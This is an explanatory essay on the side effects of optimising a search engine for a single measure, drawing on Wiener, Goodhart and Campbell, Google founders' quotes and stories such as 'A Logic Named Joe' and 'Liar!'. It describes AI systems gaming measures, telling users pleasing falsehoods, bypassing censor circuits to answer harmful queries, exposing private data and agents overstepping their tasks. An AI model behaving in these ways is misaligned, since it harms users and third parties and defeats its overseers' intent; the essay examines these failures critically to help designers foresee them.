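# Side effects of optimising a system for a single goal: the example of a search engine

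## What a search engine does and what it is told to maximise

A search engine is a computer program that takes a few words from a person and searches a very large collection for the items most likely to help. It is the best-known kind of information-retrieval system. Other kinds include library catalogues and the search box in an email program. The first search engine, Archie, appeared in 1990 and indexed files on internet servers, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Google has dominated the business for over twenty years, and it still had about 90% of the market in 2025, according to the magazine's article *Answer Engines Redefine Search*.

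Engineers optimise a search engine by comparing possible versions and keeping the one that scores best on some measure. No measure covers everything people care about, so a version that scores better can still leave somebody worse off. Designers can foresee much of that harm before they optimise anything. A search engine is a good system for practising this because nearly everyone has used one and it looks harmless.

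### One query, from crawling to ranking

Take a woman who started running a month ago and who now types "knee hurts after running".

Most of the work happened before she sat down. Programs called crawlers visit public web pages, follow the links on them, and store what they find in an index. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages. In its simplest form, a search index works like the index at the back of a book, listing the pages that contain each word. The search engine fetches the lists for "knee", "hurts" and "running" and keeps the pages that appear on all three. This narrows billions of pages to a manageable number without opening any of them.

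Next comes scoring. For each page the index holds signals, such as the keywords on the page and how fresh the site is, and the program combines them into one score. A bare version of the sum would be:

score = (a × match with the query) + (b × links from other sites) + (c × freshness)

Early search engines relied on keywords and had no good way to rank credible sites above doubtful ones. PageRank, which Google introduced in 1998, scored a page by the links that pointed to it and by the standing of the sites those links came from.

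The letters a, b and c are weights, and changing them can change which page ranks first. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic's page scores 0.6 for match, 0.9 for links and 0.2 for freshness, while a new blog post scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, the clinic wins by 2.5 to 1.95. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the blog wins by 3.0 to 2.3, although neither page has changed. Real engines use far more signals and more complicated formulas, but a person or an automated process still has to set the weights.

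Ranking is the easy step. The program sorts the pages by score and shows the top of the list. In its guide for website owners, Google calls this step "serving". It says that the searcher's location and device affect the order, and that it takes no payment for ranking.

A search engine can learn from whether the user clicks on a result. It can record which result they chose, how long they stayed away, and whether they came back and tried other words. Over millions of searches, it can adjust its weights so that the pages people seemed to like move up. Communications of the ACM lists visits to a site among the signals that help raise its ranking. But somebody must first decide what counts as a successful search, and that decision matters more than any single weight.

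### The need, the goal and the measure

The woman has entered a race that is two weeks away and needs to know whether she can keep training, but she didn't include any of this in her search.

The designers' goal is a description in words of what they want from the system. Google's phrase is "the most relevant results", where relevance means how well an item meets the need behind the query. A program can't compute relevance directly, so the engineers also choose a measure, which is the number the system is built to maximise. Suppose it is the share of searches in which the person clicks a result and doesn't return to the list within thirty seconds. This measure is invented, but any engine that logs clicks could calculate it.

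Some of what the woman means is lost at every step from her head to the code. Her four words leave out the race. One remedy is to ask her. In 2009 Daniel Tunkelang, a co-founder of the search company Endeca, recommended tools that let people clarify what they mean, in place of an engine that guesses. Pontin (2009), in *On Answers*, discussed that proposal alongside a broader point, that the answers people get reflect the designers' ideas of what is worth knowing. He argued that a list of links already assumes that popular pages are good ones.

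The goal also leaves out everyone except the searcher, including the clinic that wrote the page, the blogger and the woman's doctor.

The measure is cruder than the goal. If the searcher stays away from the results list for thirty seconds, that counts as success, whether she found her answer, was still hunting for it in a long and confusing page, or gave up and rang a friend. A page that tells her in its first line to rest for a week counts as a failure if she returns to the list within ten seconds to look up something else.

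### Two ways for it to go wrong

When people push a system hard towards one simple aim, two sorts of trouble turn up, and it pays to keep them apart.

A side effect occurs when a system achieves its goal exactly as the designers meant it, but harms something the goal left out. Imagine that the engine prints a correct two-sentence answer at the top of the page. The woman reads it, rests, and runs her race, but the clinic whose page supplied the answer gets no visitor. This is already happening. The Pew Research Center found that just 1% of Google users who met an AI-written summary clicked on a link inside it, as Communications of the ACM reported. Marti Hearst, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine she feared that if search engines stop sending people to web pages, people will have little reason to go on writing them. That decline in writing is a forecast,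 but it could happen without any part of the engine malfunctioning.

At other times the measure rises without any progress toward the goal, which is called gaming the measure. Under the thirty-second rule, if pages with alarming titles and slow openings hold people longest, the learning step may shift its weights to favour them. The woman spends twenty-five minutes reading about cartilage surgery and goes to bed worried, but the log records a successful search. Nobody at the company intended this, and nobody had to cheat, though an outsider could get the same result on purpose by padding a page.

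A useful test is to ask the designers whether the outcome is what they wanted for the searcher. They would say yes for the woman who rested and ran, and no for the woman who lay awake. The remedies also differ, because a better measure would help the worried woman but not the clinic. It could easily leave the clinic worse off, since an engine that got better at answering questions on the spot would send even fewer visitors there. Real cases often involve both problems.

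### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this warning long before the web existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) urged readers to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts. A simple version gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning version stops now and then to go through the record of past games and work out which weights would have correlated most closely with winning. A search engine does the same with clicks. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener used this to argue against the comforting view that a machine can only produce what somebody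 put into it.

Training a machine to win is fairly safe in draughts, because winning is the whole point of playing. Wiener worried about cases where a machine could score well without achieving what people wanted. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so the training would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory didn't match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. He also gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory set for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

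Wiener warned about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to correct in time. Engineers can change a search engine's weights tomorrow, but only if they know they should. The factory owner could have stopped his line on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. Engineers are in much the same position when a search engine worries its users but its log records their searches as successful.

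Economists approached the problem differently. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled advising the Bank of England, where around 1970 he helped to show that Britain's money supply had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for dropping its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new rules, under which banks competed so fiercely for deposits that some customers may have profited by borrowing money and depositing it straight back, while critics blamed lax policy.

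Two details favour something like Goodhart's reading. The relationship for a narrower definition of money, which the Bank was not relying on in the same way, stayed stable through the boom. Goodhart also noted that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition the central bank had picked. Chance may explain some of this, since central banks picked whichever relationship had looked steadiest so far, and some of that steadiness may have been luck. But luck alone would leave the chosen relationship about as stable as the others, so it doesn't explain why that relationship was almost always the worst.

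Goodhart turned the observation into a joke at a conference in Sydney that the Reserve Bank of Australia dates to July 1975. The joke became Goodhart's law, which economists such as Takeda and Ueda quote as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He credited Strathern with a 1997 version that is now better known than his: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

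At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the test. They argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. They were partly right, because the contract specified the scores but not the learning that the scores were supposed to measure. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, though it ranged from American police departments to Soviet factories that made only the largest nails when their quota was set by weight.

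Wiener, Goodhart and Campbell mostly describe measures that diverge from the goals they stand for. The discussion of choosing a measure covers the mathematics of this divergence. Their work is less useful for explaining the case of the clinic, which loses visitors when everything works as intended.

### Rankers, answer engines and agents

The program described so far is a ranker. It only puts existing pages in order, and the person reads and judges them. An answer engine writes one answer from the pages it finds. It usually does this with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Engineers call feeding the retrieved pages into that model retrieval-augmented generation. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Asked about the knee, a ranker lists the clinic's page, an answer engine writes "rest for a week", and an agent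 might book a physiotherapist and withdraw the woman from her race.

More can go wrong as a search engine moves from ranking results to writing answers to acting as an agent. A bad ranking still leaves other results in view, while a bad answer may hide that there were any. Even the citations can mislead, because the model often writes its text first and looks for supporting evidence afterwards, as Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam told Communications of the ACM. Such an answer would still get full marks on a measure that counted citations. If an agent makes a mistake, the woman may find out only when the race organisers write to her. Whether that makes agents too risky for the job depends on how much a system should do on its own, which is disputed.

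People in 2026 use all of these, often on the same page. Google put AI-written summaries above its ranked links in May 2024. A year later they appeared on nearly 20% of queries, up from 6% in January 2025, according to the marketing firm Semrush, and Google's parent company claimed they had over two billion monthly users. Communications of the ACM collected these figures from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The figures are also more than a year old, and the market was changing fast, so today's share is probably higher. Agents are harder to count because often no human reads the results of their searches. Ryen White of Microsoft Research suggested that human use of search engines may already have peaked. He pointed out that a list of ten links suits the limits of human attention, while a language model could work through thousands of documents without ranking them.

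Foreseeing the effects of any such system largely depends on asking questions in a sensible order. The first step is to imagine the engine achieving its goal perfectly, because anything that still goes wrong is a side effect rather than a defect. Stories about machines that answer every question supply more cases. The next questions are which measure to choose, how the people who write pages and the people who search are likely to react, and how much the system may do without asking. Limits and tests come after that, because people can only test for harms they have thought of.

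## Imagining a search engine that achieves its goal perfectly

Anyone can run this thought experiment with a pencil, before engineers have built anything. It has three steps:

1. Write the goal in one sentence.
2. Suppose the engine meets that goal completely, for everybody and on every query, with no limit on its cost or its cleverness.
3. List everything that had to change to make this possible, and everything that would change as a result.

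It's tempting to stop after the second step, because a world where everyone gets good answers sounds like a fine place to live.

While writing a book about search, Battelle (2004) asked his blog readers what the world might look like "if we had perfect search", and what threats and opportunities would follow. One reader imagined doctors instantly checking drug interactions and police officers retrieving everything on record about a suspect in front of them. The reader considered both to be benefits, but a suspect might object to the police having such access.

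Imagining perfect search is still useful, even though the several others who replied that it was impossible were probably right. Most of the effects arrive gradually as search improves, and imagining the extreme makes them easier to notice. Websites like the physiotherapy clinic's are already losing visitors to engines that are far from perfect.

Researchers have written little about what the ideal search engine should be. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a search engine ethically good, and finds the topic neglected even though the internet is decades old.

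### Writing the goal down

Google's leaders spent years describing their ideal search engine. The best-known description, on an old corporate page called *Technology Overview*, is from Larry Page, who founded the company with Sergey Brin. Page said the perfect search engine "understands exactly what you mean" and returns "exactly what you want".

Page had gone further in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. He called artificial intelligence the ultimate version of Google, because an engine that could answer any question would have to understand everything on the web. He also said that Google was nowhere near this. In the same interview, which the Academy of Achievement published as *Larry Page*, Brin said he hoped to give people instant access to "any information anybody ever wants".

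Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive for most of the next decade, described the goal more strictly. At a conference in May 2007, according to Google's transcript, *Eric Schmidt* (2007), he said the goal was for you to ask a question and get "exactly one answer, which is always the right answer". *Can Google Ever Provide "Exactly The Right Answer"?* (2009), from Search Engine Roundtable, reports that he told TechCrunch much the same two years later. By 2011 he was telling another conference that Google wanted to move from answering with links to computing answers, according to Nieman Lab (2011).

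These similar sentences would lead to different engines. Page's official definition ends with what you *want*. In July 2002, *The mind of God* (Willison, 2002) quoted an interview in which Brin said a perfect search engine would be "the mind of God", and then gave Page's definition as knowing what you want and giving back what you *need*. The woman with the sore knee wants to hear that she can run her race in two weeks, but she may need to hear that she can't. An engine that perfectly gave people what they wanted would tell her that she can.

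The job would also never be finished. In a question session at Stanford in May 2002, a speaker whom O'Reilly identifies as Page said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine amounted to artificial intelligence. In the recording, Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), he explains that search means being able to answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything". Schmidt's list of future queries in 2007 included "What should I do tomorrow?" and "What job should I take?" Nobody could say when an engine had finished with questions like those, whereas a library catalogue is complete once it lists every book in the library.

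For this thought experiment, suppose the search engine's goal is that everyone who asks a question immediately gets the right answer for them. This goal leaves out the people who wrote the pages, the people the questions are about, and whatever the asker does next.

### If the engine succeeds honestly

This section first assumes that the engine does exactly what the sentence describes and that nobody cheats. Brin once compared the ultimate search engine to HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, and hoped it would never have a "bug" like the one that made HAL kill the crew, as The Japan Times (2016) recalled. The engine imagined here has no bugs, so all the changes described below happen while it is working perfectly.

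First, the search engine needs to know a great deal about the woman. The right answer depends on her race, her old injuries and how upset she would be to miss the start, and her four-word query includes none of this. Schmidt said Google couldn't answer the question about tomorrow because "we don't know enough about you". A few days earlier, in another talk that Google (2007) transcribed, he had described a computer so personal that it could almost mimic the way you think, an idea he found powerful and "a little creepy sometimes". Page defended Google's social network on similar grounds. According to MIT Technology Review (2012), he said Google had to understand things deeply, including people, to meet people's information needs.

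Michael Zimmer's doctoral dissertation, *The Quest for the Perfect Search Engine* (2007), examined what this ideal meant for the flow of personal information. In a later paper, whose abstract Vaidhyanathan (2008) reposted, Zimmer argued that combining search with the personal information people share online "necessarily requires" widespread monitoring of what they do and think about.

"Necessarily" is a little strong, because the engine could ask the woman whether she has a race coming up. One of Battelle's readers wanted an engine like this, which would treat everyone as a stranger and ask a few sharp questions. It would work well for questions about knees but badly for "What job should I take?", where the interview might last a week and break the promise of an immediate answer. So the amount of watching depends on how much the designers care about speed and which questions they want the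 engine to answer. Google itself had conflicting aims in 2007, when Schmidt wished for more personal data and, in the same conversation, explained a new policy of letting the logs of people's searches expire after 18 to 24 months.

Another of Battelle's readers argued that one list of results for everybody would never be good enough. The reader remembered, without being able to name the study, that two people judging results for the same query agree about relevance only 80% of the time. If the figure is roughly right, an engine that couldn't tell which of the two was searching would be wrong for one of them on about a fifth of the results, however good its ranking.

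Brin's word "anybody" includes people whose questions could lead to harm. The race organisers publish a list of entrants with start times. A man the woman has been avoiding types her name, and the engine correctly answers his question by telling him where she will be at nine o'clock on Sunday. She never published her whereabouts, but an engine that understands everything on the web could work them out from a start list, a club photograph and a neighbour's blog. The same engine gives a poison recipe to anyone who asks. Battelle's readers anticipated some of these problems. One suggested that most people would just search for "people I could sue for money and win". Another expected society to split into people who are in the index and people who have stayed out of it, with those inside slowly forgetting that the others exist.

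The engine should refuse such requests, but the designers would then have changed the goal, which originally had no exceptions. A large part of the exercise's purpose is to find the missing exceptions before anyone gets hurt. They are harder to write than they look, because a nurse and a poisoner may type the same words about the same drug, and the engine would need to know more about each of them to treat them differently. A rule that protects some people could therefore increase the monitoring of everyone.

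The engine also gives people little reason to visit the pages it draws on. In 2007, a member of Schmidt's audience had noticed that he could read his email inside Google's desktop search without opening his email program. If web search went the same way, he said, a publisher's only visitor might one day be Google's crawler. Schmidt thought this unlikely, but promised that if it happened, Google would send publishers data on how people used their content. That data would be useful, but it wouldn't pay publishers for their work.

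Schmidt also said that Google didn't want to keep traffic from publishers. Three years earlier, Page had put this even more plainly, telling Playboy (2004) that he wanted to get people "out of Google and to the right place" quickly. An engine that gives one complete answer doesn't need to send people to other sites, so the two ideals conflict more as the engine improves. The newsletter Escape the Algorithm, in *For WIRED*, compares the two kinds of service to a physician and a librarian. The physician gives a diagnosis and spares the patient the details, while the librarian directs people to books and the people who wrote them. By this account, Google began as a librarian and has spent the past ten years becoming more like a physician.

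If people stopped writing web pages, as Marti Hearst fears, even an engine that was perfect in its first year might be badly out of date by its tenth. Finding out how writers really behave when their visitors disappear would take evidence, which the thought experiment can't provide.

Finally, the engine gives one answer even when the right answer depends on how the question is interpreted. *Search Engines and Oracles*, a forum discussion, describes a case from 2014 in which somebody asked the answer engine Wolfram Alpha who the first ruler of Russia was, and it replied "Vladimir Putin". This was partly a mistake, because the program had ignored the word "first" and treated the question as a request for Russia's ruler on that day's date. A perfect engine wouldn't do that, but it would still have to decide what counts as Russia and what counts as a ruler. Depending on the choice, the answer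 could be a medieval prince of Kievan Rus, a tsar or Boris Yeltsin. A history student might want any of the three, and a good teacher would ask which period the student had in mind.

The problem is worse when people disagree about more than definitions. *A moral dilemma for an intelligent search engine* (World of Weird Things, 2013) considers queries about evolution and sex education. An engine could guess people's views from where they live and show them pages that match. The post grants that this makes statistical sense but says it would keep everyone in their own echo chamber. If the engine contradicts people instead, many will decide it is broken. Under Page's wording, a perfect engine gives people exactly what they want, so it would keep them in the echo chamber.

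### Would perfect technology give perfect answers?

Some researchers think the problem starts with the assumption that a perfect answer exists. Benno Stein of Bauhaus University in Weimar told MIT Technology Review that even perfect technology would not produce perfect answers. "We don't know what a good answer is because the world is complex," he said. He added that people forget this when they see a direct answer. Stein had published a paper on the problem in 2020 with his colleagues Martin Potthast and Matthias Hagen, who sums it up by saying that the answer to most questions is "It depends".

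Chirag Shah, who studies how people search, agrees. He argues that a single answer hides where the information came from and whether the sources disagreed, so users have to trust the system completely. He also points out that people often search to explore a subject, before they have a particular question in mind. The linguist Emily Bender objects to the idea of an all-knowing computer, which she calls the Star Trek fantasy. Google's own *Building the search engine of the future* sets Page's definition beside its author's childhood dream of the computer in *Star Trek*. Bender finds it infantilising to suppose that people get information by asking an expert and being handed the answer.

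If Stein is right, nobody can carry out the second step of the experiment as Schmidt would have written it. You can't suppose that an engine always gives the one right answer if many questions don't have one.

This is a strong objection to Schmidt's sentence but a weaker one to search in general, because some questions do have a right answer. Bender, for example, uses a voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units for recipes. But Google once answered the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", which some 40 million people speak. Better technology could not have found the right answer to that question, because it doesn't have one. Shah thinks a search tool should be able to tell people when they have asked a dumb question.

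The woman's query falls somewhere in between. Somebody who has examined her knee can give a fairly definite answer about whether she can run in two weeks. But if running will hurt and probably do no lasting damage, whether she should run depends on how much the race matters to her.

The thought experiment still works if the goal is reworded to allow for this. "The right answer" could mean whatever would help the asker most, such as a list of pages, a question back, or a summary of a disagreement. Stein suggests that engines could give reasons for their answers and set out the arguments on different sides. An engine that did this perfectly would handle questions about Russia and evolution far better, but it would still need to know about the woman, would still find her for the man she is avoiding, and might still leave the clinic without visitors.

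Stein also sees a difficulty with his own remedy. Most people choose the convenient option, and someone who never looks at the second page of results won't want to read several arguments. Brin said in the 2004 interview that if something really mattered to him, he wouldn't take the first search result as "God's word". He and Page both praised the internet for letting people check several sources. An engine that gave exactly one answer would take this habit away from anyone who relied on it, because they would no longer see several sources.

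### If only the score matters

Now replace the goal with a number. Suppose the engineers build the system to raise the percentage of queries it answers correctly, and suppose, generously, that they can tell a correct answer from a wrong one every time. This is a much better measure than the thirty-second rule, since a worried woman reading about cartilage surgery doesn't count as a success. The percentage can still go up in at least six ways:

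1. Better ranking. The clinic's page moves up for the people it would help, which is what the designers had in mind.
2. Easier questions. As soon as the woman has typed "knee", the search box suggests "knee joint how many bones".
3. Changed users. People get used to asking only for simple facts, and those with complicated problems give up and go elsewhere.
4. Changed documents. The clinic cuts its paragraph about exceptions because the engine prefers pages with one clean sentence to lift.
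5. A changed world. An agent that can make bookings reserves every physiotherapist in town but one, and the question of who is free on Thursday then has a very simple answer.
6. More data and computing power. The company records more of what people do and buys more machines, at a cost in privacy and electricity that the percentage leaves out.

Some of these routes have respectable versions. Search Engine Watch, in *If Search Engines Could Read Your Mind*, blames much of the trouble with search on people who type two or three vague words and expect the engine to guess the rest. Tools that suggest extra terms often improve their results. Such a tool could help the woman say what she means, or it could lead her to a question she never had. Whether a search engine could take the stranger routes depends on what its designers let it do by itself.

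We can calculate the size of the incentive with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people each ask one question. Seventy of the questions are easy, and the engine answers 95% of them, or 66.5 on average. The other thirty are hard, and it answers 40% of them, or 12 on average. Its score is therefore 78.5%.

If the engineers improved the search itself so that it answered half of the 30 hard questions correctly, the score would rise to 81.5%. If the engine instead steered 15 of the people with hard questions towards easy ones, it would receive 85 easy questions and 15 hard ones, and the score would be 86.75%. If everyone with a hard question gave up and left, only the 70 easy questions would remain, and the score would be 95%.

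| What happens | Questions asked | Score | Hard questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70 easy, 30 hard | 78.5% | 12 |
| Search improves on hard questions | 70 easy, 30 hard | 81.5% | 15 |
| The engine steers 15 people to easy questions | 85 easy, 15 hard | 86.75% | 6 |
| Everyone with a hard question leaves | 70 easy, 0 hard | 95% | 0 |

The engine's score is highest when its service is worst for the people who most needed help. Every answer it counts as correct really is correct. The score went up because the mix of questions changed, which the percentage cannot show.

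Steering is also an easy way to raise the score. Each person who moves from a hard question to an easy one adds 0.55 points, because the chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 95%. Six such people add 3.3 points, more than the whole improvement in the search. To reach 86.75% without steering, the engine would have to answer 67.5% of the hard questions correctly, up from 40%.

The engineers could count correct answers instead of taking a percentage. Driving people away would then lower the score, from 78.5 to 66.5, but steering them towards easier questions would still raise it, to 86.75. Steering isn't always wrong. Some hard questions are easy ones that somebody has worded badly, and a person who is led to the clearer wording gets the answer they wanted. But the count doesn't distinguish that person from someone who got the answer to a different question.

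All of this could happen without any scheming by the computer or the company. Engineers might try two versions of the suggestion box and keep the one with the higher score, without noticing that it scored higher because it nudged people towards simple questions.

The calculation shows that these routes exist and which would bring the largest gain, but not which one a real system would take. That depends on which parts of the system the engineers can adjust, how much effort each change takes, how soon its effect appears in the tests, and whether anyone monitors the hard questions separately. A plain ranker that can only adjust its weights might well improve its ranking and do little else. The six routes are not a forecast, but a designer can use them as a list and ask what would stop the system from taking each one.

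Improving the search honestly may not even raise the score. Brin told Playboy in 2004 that people's questions had become "far more challenging and complex" and that their expectations had grown. Suppose the better engine, which answers half of the hard questions, attracts more of them, so that 40 of the next 100 questions are hard. It answers 57 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, for a score of 77%. The score is lower than it was before the improvement, even though the engine answered eight more hard questions that month than it used to.

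## What stories about answering machines show

Any list of the effects of a perfect search engine will be incomplete, and fiction writers have been adding to it for decades. A designer can use their stories as test cases. In each one, somebody sets a goal, a machine or a spell pursues it, and something goes wrong that the goal didn't cover. The designer can check whether her own goal has the same gap.

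### A machine that answers everyone

Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) describes something close to the home internet. Almost every household owns a "logic", a screen with keys, and the narrator repairs them. Each logic connects to the "tank", a building full of stored facts and recorded broadcasts, with links to other tanks all over the country. People use their logics to make video calls, check share prices, keep accounts and look things up. Censor circuits block some questions.

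A fault on the assembly line, too small for any gauge to detect, gives one logic a will of its own. The narrator, who later names it Joe, insists that it isn't vicious and only "wants to work right". One Sunday the Korlanovitch family goes out and leaves Joe running. Joe explores the tank, finds that logics could do far more than people ask of them, and rearranges the circuits so that logics everywhere offer to tell their users how to do anything. The censor circuits interfere with this service, so Joe bypasses them.

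One of the narrator's colleagues jokingly asks a logic how to get rid of his wife. It asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then suggests pea soup coloured with green shoe polish, which contains a poison that kills only blonde women. It adds that the police probably won't suspect him. A drunk learns that a spoonful of a certain shampoo will sober him up, and he gets rich selling it. A boy of fourteen asks how to make money fast and spends two thousand counterfeit credits before anyone catches him. There are 54 more robberies than usual in 24 hours, all expertly planned. Then the Korlanovitches come home, the tired father turns Joe off, and the offers stop everywhere at once, though nobody connects the two events.

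On Monday the children turn Joe back on. Laurine, a former girlfriend of the narrator who has had four husbands and shot one of them, asks her hotel's logic how to find him. Joe can't answer, because the narrator keeps his home logic unlisted and the tank has no record of it. So Joe changes the service for everybody. Logics start asking people for their names, and they demonstrate the new service by reciting what the tank holds on each person. The narrator's wife sees her debts, her husband's wages, his three arrests and the three weeks when she left him. She then discovers she can get the same information about her neighbours. When the narrator types his own name, the logic asks whether he was ever called Ducky, and connects him to Laurine.

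The whole town has lost its privacy so that Joe could answer one query about one man, yet a log of answered questions would record this as a success.

By now the technicians at the tank are blocking data one subject at a time. They have finished with high explosives and are working on murder, while other circuits shift money from bank to bank. The narrator tells them to shut down the tank, but they can't, because for years it has done the computing for every business office, distributed 94% of broadcasts, carried everyone's calls and recorded every business agreement. Without it, a technician says, people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run".

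Joe has an off switch, which the father used without hesitation. But nobody knows that Joe is the cause, and the only switch the technicians know about would stop everything else too. The narrator works out that only a logic could have set up such circuits. From a coin-operated logic in a restaurant, he asks whether a logic could be modified to do long-term planning, and where to find one that has been. The screen shows the Korlanovitch address. Joe has no goal of staying switched on, so it answers a question about its own whereabouts like any other. The narrator swaps Joe for a spare and puts it in his cellar. He is sometimes tempted to turn it on again and ask how an old man can stop being old.

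Joe's goal covers only the person who asks. Many of the answers are excellent. Researchers who have spent thirty years trying to make vacuum tubes work without heat get the answer immediately. The narrator blames the chaos on "too many answers being given to too many questions". A retired preacher asks how to cure the human race of lust and learns how to build a transmitter that would do it, but he fails only because he doesn't think to ask how to pay for it.

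The logics had rules against the worst answers, but the engineers had built those rules as separate circuits, outside the goal, so they were obstacles to a machine that pursued only the goal. Refusal rules in a real search engine have a similar weakness if the main measure counts every refusal as a failed search, because each round of optimisation will then favour versions that refuse less.

### Answers that please and predictions that come true

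Unlike Joe, Herbie, the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), tells lies. Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, and Herbie can read minds because of another manufacturing fault, so it knows when a true answer will hurt. It falsely tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves also loves her, and an ambitious mathematician that his director has resigned and that he will succeed him. The rule against harm does not account for the pain that a comforting lie causes later. Calvin finally breaks Herbie by confronting it with a question where both answering and keeping silent would hurt somebody.

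A search engine could also learn to tell people what they want to hear, without reading minds. Suppose it learns from the ratings people give its answers, and people with sore knees give higher ratings to "you can run" than to "you can't". Training would make it more likely to give the pleasing answer, although nobody had programmed it to lie.

Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a machine whose only goal is to predict accurately. It learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. An intern at the company points out that people act on what they read, so a prediction may come true because the machine made it, and there may be several such predictions to choose from. Suppose a search engine predicts that the woman's race will sell out by Friday, and it does because runners read this and rush to enter. If the engine had predicted that there would be plenty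 of places, nobody would have rushed, and that might have come true too. Both predictions would then score equally well for accuracy, so the measure gives no reason to choose the one that is better for the runners.

Demski's characters disagree about how far this would go. A mathematician argues that a machine which merely adjusts its predictions towards past observations won't necessarily settle on self-fulfilling ones, and might cycle between different predictions. An economist compares the learning process to a prediction market, where someone can make money by causing an event that nobody else expects. Rewarding good predictions might therefore also reward making the world less predictable. Demski has since said that he doesn't confidently endorse any character's view, and that he meant the ending partly as a sign that none of them had got it right. Formal results on self-fulfilling predictions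 also bear on how searchers change, but even without them it is clear that the goal "be accurate" doesn't account for the machine's influence on the events it predicts.

### Advice that nobody regrets

An obvious safeguard is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they took the advice. Scott Alexander's story "The Whispering Earring", posted on his blog as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012), describes a device whose users would always say yes.

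The earring whispers advice that always aims at the wearer's happiness and is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. An old book records the histories of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the advice. The earring starts by advising on major decisions, moves on to bedtimes and breakfast, and ends by dictating single muscle movements, such as how far to contract the biceps. Wearers usually become rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial notice that the thinking part of the brain has wasted away.

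The earring first tells each wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. A company does much the same when it warns people only once, when they first use a product.

Readers have argued ever since about whether anything went wrong. One of the first to comment on the blog didn't see why it mattered who was living such a good life, as long as somebody was. Scott replied by asking whether the commenter would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived their life better than they would have. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* defends the earring at more length, arguing that anything able to reproduce a person's behaviour, memories and values must contain a very accurate model of that person, and that such a model could count as the person. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected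 that the earring isn't the wearer, because it pursues the same goals with more effective decisions than the wearer would have made. The story supports this objection, because the earring's advice is by definition better than the wearer's own ideas.

Search engine designers can start from a plainer point in another discussion, *Sadly the whispering earring*, without settling what makes someone the same person. A reader there notes that the wearer's capacity for complex thought declines because the earring supplies the right course of action, not because it attacks the brain. One of the blog's original readers asked whether people learn faster with the earring, which would make it a learning aid. Another planned to wear it for a day or two each week and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice with no plausible reason behind it. A survey of satisfied wearers would not show which of them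 could still follow that plan.

A third reader complained that the shrunken brains made the danger too obvious, since anyone who knew about them would refuse to wear the earring. He imagined a pair of glasses that make good choices look attractive, so that salad tastes better and swindlers look like swindlers. A knob sets the strength from 0 to 1. At 0.1 the glasses protect you only from the tricks you are most vulnerable to, and every turn of the knob is your own choice. The glasses are a better model of a search engine than the earring, because people come to depend on a search engine in small steps that each seem sensible.

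### Pages without readers

A story can also be about the people or programs that write the pages a search engine ranks. In Effie Seiberg's *Bots All the Way Down*, published in Lightspeed, a program writes recipe pages for an online grocery. Its job is to get those pages high in the search results and sell ingredients. It presents one squash soup as a diet recipe, a beginner's recipe and a recipe to impress your date. The program studies all the advice it can find on how to rank better, including tricks for adding text that only other programs will see.

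Then shoppers begin to spend less time on the pages and less money in the shop. If the program writes in a way that people like, its pages fall in the ranking and lose visitors, but if it writes for the ranking, its visitors buy less. Sales eventually reach zero. The program investigates and finds that other programs wrote the advice it has been following, and that its remaining visitors are also programs.

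The programs that write these pages are gaming the search engine's measure, though the engine may be ranking pages exactly as its rules require. Later in Lightspeed's story, a burst of charged particles from the sun hits a data centre, and the programs wake up and found their own internet, but a designer can ignore that part.

### The older wish stories

People told stories about badly worded goals long before computers. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the word that stops it. He chops it in half, and both halves go on fetching water. His order didn't specify how much water was enough, the same omission that ruined Wiener's bottle manufacturer. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for £200 without specifying how the money should arrive. Their son dies in an accident at work, and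 his employers pay them £200 in compensation.

In wish stories the magic acts by itself, and the harm usually falls on the person who made the wish. Joe only gives instructions, so a person still has to commit the murder, and the victims are mostly people who asked for nothing. A ranker or an answer engine is more like Joe. An agent that can make bookings and payments is closer to the monkey's paw, because its user sees the result before finding out how the agent got it.

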